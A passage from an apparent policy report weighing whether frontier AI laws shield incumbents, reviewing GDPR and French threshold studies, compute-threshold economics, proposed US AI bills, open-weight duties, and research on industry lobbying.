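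Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. The study measures concentration by adding the squares of the vendors' market shares, in percentage points. A vendor's share is its share of all the links between websites and vendors, not of revenue. Four equal companies would score 2,500 (4 × 25²). Under the American merger guidelines at the time, a market above that level was highly concentrated.

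| Market | Score before the GDPR | Score one week after | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The often-quoted 17% increase in concentration was from one very low score to another, in a market defined to include vendors that do not compete with each other. The increase had almost disappeared by December, except in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6.2% in the first week.

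The study has no control group, because websites outside Europe changed their behaviour too, and it has only one observation from before the deadline. The drop is still convincing because about three quarters of it happened within two days. The recovery is harder to interpret because vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year. Regulators also fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so many website owners may have decided they could return to their old practices. Peukert and colleagues, who observed websites as an American visitor would see them, also found that concentration rose and that Google played the dominant role.

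These results show that small vendors lost customers. They do not show that the vendors failed because they could not afford to comply, which is what the fixed-cost model would predict. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors for their better product or lower legal risk. A law can therefore help a large company without directly costing its rivals anything.

### Apps that disappeared

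Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. Because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, the missing ones were not all worthless. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

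Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) raised a serious objection to blaming the GDPR for the disappearance of a third of all apps. They pointed out that Google was removing apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that all apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then carried out its first large purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store did not collapse in a similar way, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

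The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it also happened on Apple's store, where the number of new apps had halved by late 2018. Google's purge cannot explain that. But the GDPR applied to apps on both stores, so comparing the stores cannot isolate its effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up, but it is the most direct evidence that the law itself kept some products off the market.

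### Investment in new companies

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital investment in the EU and the United States. It estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of deals in Europe by 17.6% and the average deal size by 39.6%, but it used only about four months of data from after the GDPR took effect. The version published in 2021 used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and estimated a 26.1% fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies up to three years old, the fall was 30.3%. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results.

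The main weakness of this comparison is that the GDPR may also have affected the American comparison group. If an investor responds to the GDPR by funding a company in Texas instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and America gains one, so the gap widens by two deals. The figures also measure only how Europe did relative to the United States. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a review of the evidence, points out that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021.

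*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed the finding by separating deals led by American investors from those led by European investors. Deals in Europe led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in the United States. Those led by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that estimate was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors.

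A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. This removes the effect of any change that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a general loss of interest in Europe. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. The GDPR probably made distant investors more reluctant to back young European data companies on their own, but it is less certain how much funding those companies lost overall.

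### Costs for small and large companies

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring whether compliance costs small companies more than large ones. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare companies operating only within the EU with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. From this shift, they calculated that the law had made data 22% more expensive to use. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest fifth.

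Small companies' data costs therefore rose about twice as much as large companies', but data is a minor expense for most companies. For software companies, the higher price of data raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.32%. Data and computing make up about 11.8% of their spending, so their total costs rose by only about 0.6%. The increase was 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. With increases this low, the difference between small and large companies would rarely decide which ones survive. However, the study leaves out fixed costs such as legal advice, which are the most likely to keep small companies out of the market.

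Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 22% figure. The GDPR regulates both storing personal data and computing on it, so they see no reason why it would make companies shift from one to the other. The largest falls were in manufacturing, which uses less personal data than most services. They suspect that the AI boom explains much of the gap, since American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate, but they do not as easily explain why small companies seem to have faced larger increases than big ones in the same industry.

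### Companies that stop at 49 employees

Economists can use French labour law to measure how strongly a size threshold discourages companies from growing. A company that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council and take on many other duties. If these duties cost nothing, about as many companies would have 50 employees as 49, so economists can estimate the cost from how many companies stay just below the threshold.

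Suppose a company loses €1,000 a year multiplied by the square of the difference between its actual and ideal number of employees. If regulation costs €100,000 a year for any company with at least 50 employees, a company that would ideally employ 52 will stop at 49, because staying small loses it only €9,000 a year (3² × €1,000). Every other company with an ideal size above 49 and below 59 will also stop there, since the loss from staying small reaches €100,000 only at an ideal size of 59 (10² × €1,000). An economist who finds unusually many companies at 49 employees and a gap up to 59 can therefore infer the €100,000 cost. But the estimate will be too high if some companies only appear small because they misreport their staff or split themselves in two.

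*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study patents. Its data covered more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank. The share of companies that innovate drops just below 50 employees. An unexpected increase in demand normally leads companies to innovate more, but it had less effect on those just below the threshold. This makes sense, because a successful invention would make such a company grow and take on the new duties.

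The 2021 version of the paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5.4%. Four fifths of the loss came from individual companies innovating less, and the rest from having fewer new companies and too many small ones. The harm was limited to incremental improvements. A company may accept the cost of growing past the employee threshold where the rules take effect for a breakthrough, but not for a small gain. The pattern at the threshold is strong evidence, since companies with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike. The national figure is less certain because it depends on an economic model, and it doesn't count what employees gained from the rules.

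The French method could not measure any such effect at the $500 million revenue threshold in the American AI laws, because it needs thousands of companies near the threshold.

### When rules encourage innovation

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, argued that strict environmental rules can make companies find better ways of working, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying. Economists usually test two versions of this "Porter hypothesis". The weak version is that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind. The strong version is that regulated companies end up more productive or profitable than before.

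The weak version has reasonable support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries with higher environmental compliance costs later spent more on research, but did not find that they produced more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the EU's carbon market by comparing companies it covered with similar ones that were exempt because their plants were too small. The market increased the regulated companies' low-carbon patents by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents.

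The evidence is weaker for the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that the innovation prompted by environmental rules earns companies more than the rules cost them. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 industrial sites in seven countries and found that strict rules encouraged environmental research, but the benefits did not cover the cost of the rules. Companies direct their innovation at what the law requires, and customers may not pay extra for the results.

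The GDPR had a similar effect. Websites more than doubled their use of privacy-compliance vendors during 2018, although most sites used none. Martin and von Grafenstein trace an industry of compliance software to the law, and note that much of it seems to have developed in America. They also describe studies of German companies that found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales of products that were new to the company but not to the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9%. One explanation is that companies discovered useful improvements while reorganising their data. Another is that they redesigned old products to comply with the law and counted this as innovation.

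The French rules had the opposite effect, discouraging small improvements but not breakthroughs. A fixed cost of growing matters less to a company with a very valuable idea, whereas uncertainty about what the law allows may matter more to one trying something new. Regulation therefore may not consistently favour one kind of innovation.

Rules can also increase trust while favouring incumbents. When one well-known company had to ask its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, and sales increased. But only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with other companies. These responses would benefit an established company with loyal customers and hurt a start-up that relies on buying data.

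Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had done little harm to innovation, but concluded that its overall effect was significantly negative. They reject the most dramatic app and cloud studies, so their conclusion relies heavily on surveys and the venture capital research. In surveys by Bitkom, a German trade association for digital companies, 14% of companies said in 2019 that the GDPR had stopped an innovation project, and at least 56% said so in every year from 2020. Bitkom's members have an interest in looser rules, and a manager may blame the law for a project that would have failed anyway. The research institute ZEW got milder answers in 2019, when 35% of companies said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40% said it had no effect and fewer than 5% said it had helped.

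### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published estimates of the cost of complying with the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. For a system that cost €170,000 to build, the Commission expected the developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. The supporting study, led by Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend about €29,000 a year on each system, or 17% of the €170,000. The company might also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for the whole business, which would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

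Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used these figures in July 2021 to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He added that a small business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

Renda and two colleagues replied that Mueller had misused their work. The 17% figure applied only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI. If one system in ten is high-risk, a 17% cost on those systems is 1.7% of spending on AI as a whole. The €400,000 is about what a company would pay to set up the most expensive quality management system and run it for a year, and many companies already had a quality management system.

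The reply is convincing about the total cost, but less so about Mueller's example of the small business, because start-ups typically have no quality management system. The €400,000 would be 4% of annual turnover for a company that earned €10 million, but 0.04% for one that earned €1 billion. Both sides were predicting what companies would spend, not measuring it, and both had a stake in the result. The Commission had paid for Renda's study, and Mueller was arguing against the law.

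Neither estimate covers frontier AI. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added those after the Commission had published its figures. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The American state laws are even newer, and some of their duties have yet to begin. Economists have had little time to observe how any of these laws affects investment or entry.

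There is some evidence of how privacy law has affected AI. By 2024, 52% of companies in Bitkom's survey said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, compared with 24% of information-economy companies in ZEW's survey. A study of patents up to 2021, which Martin and von Grafenstein describe, found that European companies moved slightly toward kinds of AI that need less data, while their total AI patents fell by 1.1%. Another study found that American financial companies with more business in Europe later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. It covered only 11 very large companies, so it is weak evidence of whether smaller companies would benefit.

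### Applying the results to frontier AI

The GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data in Europe, including bakeries and one-person app developers, while the frontier AI laws cover a handful of developers and place most of their duties on the richest. An estimate that the GDPR reduced new apps by half, even if correct, can't be used to predict how many AI start-ups California's law will deter, because most start-ups have no duties under it. The comparison is more useful for proposals that would cover small developers or leave companies unsure how to comply.

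Exempt companies could still lose customers. A hospital choosing between two AI models might prefer the one whose developer publishes a safety framework and undergoes an audit, much as websites kept Google and dropped its smaller rivals. A small developer could comply voluntarily, but it would then bear the costs that the exemption was meant to spare it.

The studies also measure companies' losses more often than the public's gains. Demirer and colleagues put the GDPR's cost to business at €18.1 billion a year, or about €50 per person in the euro area, but did not measure whether people's privacy improved by that much. Johnson found some objective improvements in privacy in his review, but called the effect on consumers "elusive". CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, thinks precise totals are probably unattainable, but that researchers can still establish the direction and likely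 size of the effects. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has reason to play down studies of the law's costs, but independent economists have described the same difficulties.

The benefits of regulation will be even harder to measure for frontier AI. Researchers can count apps and investment deals every month, but a law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may work for decades without any visible effect. Even if a study correctly found that such a law slightly reduced investment, that wouldn't settle whether the law was worth having.

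## Which companies an AI rule would reach

A frontier AI law can protect incumbents from competition only if it stops or slows companies that would otherwise have challenged them. How much this protection matters depends on how many challengers there are and what obstacles they already face.

### The market in 2026

Sales of AI to businesses are concentrated. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) put Anthropic's share of business AI subscriptions at 41% in June 2026 and OpenAI's at 39.5%. On the concentration measure used in the GDPR research, these two companies alone would score about 3,240 (41² + 39.5²), well above the old American threshold of 2,500. This calculation assumes that the percentages are shares of one total. If they are instead the percentages of businesses that subscribe to each company, many businesses will be counted under both, and the figures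 can't be combined this way.

Investment is concentrated too. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised $172 billion, more than half of global venture investment, according to Crunchbase, which tracks private funding.

The leading companies have changed places. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. This is evidence of competition among existing companies more than of new companies entering the market, since all three were already selling models in 2023.

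The best evidence that new companies are entering the market comes from open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026. Older abilities have also become much cheaper. Stanford's AI Index found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

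*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. These companies face real competition, mostly from one another and from open-weight developers. A rule that drove out open-weight developers would therefore harm competition more than one that burdened only the leading companies.

### Barriers that exist without regulation

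The main barrier at the frontier is the cost of computing. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing showed a computing bill of up to $750 billion over the coming years, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it lost $80.7 billion.

The $750 billion is a maximum. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the commitments in a later filing were conditional or could be cancelled. One table of firmer commitments totals $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. If complying with an AI law cost $50 million a year, ten times the figure in the earlier examples, it would add less than 0.2% to the 2027 total.

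Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Its contracts with them include $111 billion for Google's cloud service and $31 billion for Microsoft's. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which now includes xAI, under agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side will be able to end these agreements on 90 days' notice. An AI safety law would neither create nor remove this dependence, which is a matter for competition law.

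Talent and data are expensive as well. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few start-ups could survive a settlement that large. General laws such as copyright can evidently burden AI companies more than any of the state AI laws.

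A new rule could still matter if it caused delay. Suppose a start-up spends $1 billion a year and has no revenue yet. Waiting three months for government approval would cost it another $250 million, while an incumbent could keep selling its existing models. So although these other barriers are large enough to make paperwork a minor concern, a slow licensing agency could still put start-ups at a serious disadvantage.

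### How compute thresholds go out of date

Legislators use compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many.

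A training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would have covered Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same level of performance with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation required had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, and developers could reproduce it while staying well below the legal threshold.

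Falling prices cause the opposite problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues found in 2023 that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips had doubled every 2.1 years, so the price of a given amount falls by about 28% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $19 million in five years, and the threshold would cover companies that could not have afforded such a run before.

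| | Today | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for the same ability | 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Price of a run of 10^26 operations | $100 million | $37 million | $19 million |
| Price of the same ability | $100 million | $1.6 million | $0.1 million |

The last row, which combines the two trends, is the one that should worry people who fear misuse. Within a few years, a small company could afford an ability that only the richest companies can afford now, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover that small company.

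Both rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the halving time is between 5 and 14 months. At the slowest rate, the same ability would still take 1.7 × 10^25 operations after three years. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many of the gains from better methods appear only in very large training runs, so small developers may benefit less than the table implies. Prices can also stop falling when chips are scarce. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic was spending $5 billion in a quarter on short-term computing, at higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

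Training is also no longer the only thing that makes a model capable. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by working on a question for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also point out that the total computation used in training is hard to define. A developer may have to restart a failed run, or use one model to write training data for another, and the law must specify whether that computation counts. If states give different answers, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have an incentive to count in whichever way kept them below the threshold.

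A legislature could try to base the rule on dangerous abilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities, which is a serious problem while governments depend on the companies for most of what they know. LawAI, a legal research institute, views compute thresholds more favourably, as a good first filter, provided that lawmakers add exemptions, tests of what the model can do, and a capable body to update the definition. That seems right for a rule that first requires a company to run tests, since including a harmless model by mistake then does relatively little harm. A compute threshold seems less suitable if companies that cross it need permission.

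### Sacks's objection to the 10^25 line

On October 17, 2026, Sacks attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he questioned whether the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations still marks the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports that the leading models take around 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold.

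He is right about the threshold itself. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training. A training run of 10^25 operations therefore takes about 7 million hours of chip time. If an hour costs $2, the run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion.

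By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. Inflection AI, a start-up, said in November 2023 that it had trained a model with about that much computation. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

However, the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June also has a financial test. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 operations and the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run is far below both amounts. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino of Anthropic describes the draft bill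 as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

Huxiu counts only five companies that meet both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The list is probably too short. In 2024 Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^25 operations. It also spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But even with Nvidia and perhaps several other large technology companies in America and China added, the rule would still not reach an ordinary start-up.

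Sacks's word "eventually" matters because the rule's reach could grow. If chip prices keep falling at the rate above, a run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $3 million in five years. Almost any software company could then cross the compute threshold, leaving only the revenue test to limit which companies the rule covers. Start-ups can reach $500 million in revenue quickly. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, about three years after its founding. A rule of this kind could therefore end up covering successful software companies that are far behind the frontier, which the law was not written for. These companies could afford to comply, and they would still be a minority of Silicon Valley.

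Regular updates would keep the thresholds from going out of date. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The draft bill may be less flexible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because it would override state laws, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. If only Congress can change the thresholds too, they will probably come to cover some companies they shouldn't and miss others they should.

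An annual review creates its own opening for capture, because the leading companies would know more than the agency about how much computation matters, and each would know which threshold excluded its own models or included a rival's. A legislature could reduce the agency's discretion by writing a moving threshold into the law, such as a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would leave small companies outside the rule, but it would also release older models from it just as their abilities became cheap enough for almost anyone to reproduce.

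Anthropic's proposals have become more generous to small companies. Its earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. Raising that to $500 million is weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors. Opponents of AI rules have made much the same complaint about a higher compute threshold. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, a 2024 interview about a Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26, Midha said start-ups felt blindsided. The firm later backed a group that opposed the Illinois act, even though that act applies only to the very largest developers, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore answer Sacks's objection but probably not end the opposition.

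### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this argument by regulating large developers instead of particular models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They also take no position on how strict the duties should be, and these could range from disclosure to the kind of constant supervision that nuclear plants face.

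One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that AI developers resemble banks. A regulator can approve a pill once because it does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its risks badly. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models, and some dangers do not come from any one model. For example, a spy on the staff might steal a valuable training method, or the company might use an unreleased model to monitor its own security. A law about models would not cover either case. Regulating the company also removes the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report any major new abilities in its models at regular intervals.

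Other proposals mix the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations and takes into account a company's finances over the previous three years, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

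The next table applies these tests to four imaginary companies.

| Company | 10^25 line alone | Heavier duties in state laws | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act's large tier | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model of 2 × 10^25, $40 million revenue, $150 million a year on research | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Coding company: adapts another firm's model of 5 × 10^25, $900 million revenue, $400 million on research | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |
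| Research laboratory: model of 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $1.5 billion on research | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Market leader: model of 10^27, $30 billion revenue, $20 billion on research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sacks's complaint fits only the first column. The coding company is harder to classify because it depends on whether the law treats a company that adapts a model as its developer. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act generally do so only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and an American law could use the same threshold.

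The research laboratory has built a more powerful model than the start-up or the coding company and has raised a large sum from investors. But the heavier duties in the state laws depend on revenue, so they do not apply to the laboratory, which sells nothing. A spending test would cover it, and spending is also a better sign than revenue of how much risk a company can create before it has any customers.

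Companies might try to evade a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small group of companies. A company planning to spend $1.01 billion could also escape every duty in more ordinary ways, by cutting its budget by 1% or describing some research as product development.

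They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies far below the threshold, and admit they have no very good answer to it. If such abilities became common, governments might want to restrict who could possess powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They instead recommend investing heavily in society's defences, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

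Their proposal places no duties on small companies, so an incumbent cannot use the law to raise its smaller rivals' costs. But a regulator that supervises the same five to ten companies for years will depend on them for information and perhaps for future jobs. This dependence, and the companies' shared interest in milder supervision, make what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture more likely.

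Official supervision, like audits, might also draw cautious customers to the largest companies. Finance offers some evidence against this, though AI customers may behave differently. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators began to designate certain large financial companies as systemically important. The insurer MetLife sued to escape the designation and won in 2016. It evidently thought the burden of supervision outweighed the prestige.

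### Open-weight developers

The main problem for open-weight developers is that a rule could give them duties they cannot carry out. A test based on revenue or spending would exempt many of them, but a large company that publishes its weights could still have such duties, so open-weight developers need separate treatment.

| Duty | Can the developer meet it for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|
| Test the model and publish the results before release | Yes |
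| Let an outside evaluator examine it | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Only before release |
| Report serious incidents | Only those it learns about |
| Restrict access after release | Only on its own servers |

Anthropic's framework contains duties of all five kinds. Its strongest remedy, for extreme cases, is an order to restrict access to a model already in use. The developer of a closed model can comply within hours. If the model is open-weight, the order would reach only the developer's own service and any other American companies that host the model, and everyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it.

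The framework's test for unacceptable risk is harder for open-weight models to pass, so a closed model might pass while an equally capable open one fails. An evaluator would judge whether a model, as deployed with its safeguards, still poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The developer of a closed model can put filters between the user and the model, but someone who has a model's weights can leave the filters out and retrain it to answer dangerous requests.

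The closed developer would gain from this result, as market advocates would expect, but that does not prove capture, because the difference in danger is real. A better test is how much danger the release would add. If a similar model is already available to download, blocking another one protects almost nobody and removes a competitor that would have pushed prices down. American rules are especially likely to have this effect when the existing model is Chinese, since they can stop American companies from publishing a rival but cannot delete the copies already in circulation. If the new model would be the first that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the protection outweighs the lost competition, and a delay before release is worth more than it would be for a closed model because nobody can correct a mistake afterward.

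A law could also assign each duty to whoever can perform it. The developer would test the model before publishing it, and a cloud company that runs it for customers would watch for misuse and report incidents. No one would supervise people who run the model on their own machines. Cloud companies would also bear some of the costs, which the largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could afford more easily than a small host.

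## What AI companies have asked of lawmakers

Large AI companies that want the government to protect them from competitors have to ask for it, and testimony, letters and leaked documents record some of their requests. A company seeking the protection that Stigler described would ask for licences, or for duties that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. A company engaged in what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture would ask for exemptions, voluntary standards or a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones.

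A company's request to lawmakers does not prove regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses the term only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. Legislatures have not adopted most of what AI companies have proposed, so these proposals are better evidence of what the companies want than of what they have obtained.

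### Research on industry influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank employees and other specialists in AI policy. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by promoting a company's voluntary safety policy as the model for a law.

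Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, so they had no market to protect. That reason no longer applies, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument remains more plausible than the first.

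A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because complying would cost it almost nothing extra while its competitors would have to catch up.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals and chose others partly for convenience, so the counts are a guide to informed outsiders' worries in early 2024. They also observed, partly from press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

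In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75 from Reuters to count how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contested interpretation of existing laws.

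The researchers describe capture as an emergency but state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. Their count depends on what journalists choose to cover and on a broad definition of capture. A company that violates copyright law, for example, may deserve punishment, but it has not captured a regulator by doing so. The more useful result is that the most common arguments accompanying these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Companies use all three to resist rules, and none is a natural argument for a licensing system.

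Public comments to American agencies give a less alarming picture. Agencies often invite these written comments when they plan a rule or want advice. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

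Tran and colleagues found little sign of regulatory capture in the comments alone. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. But counting citations doesn't show whether an agency paid attention to a comment, and Tran and colleagues point to earlier research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence over final rules. Companies can also reach officials through lobbyists. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

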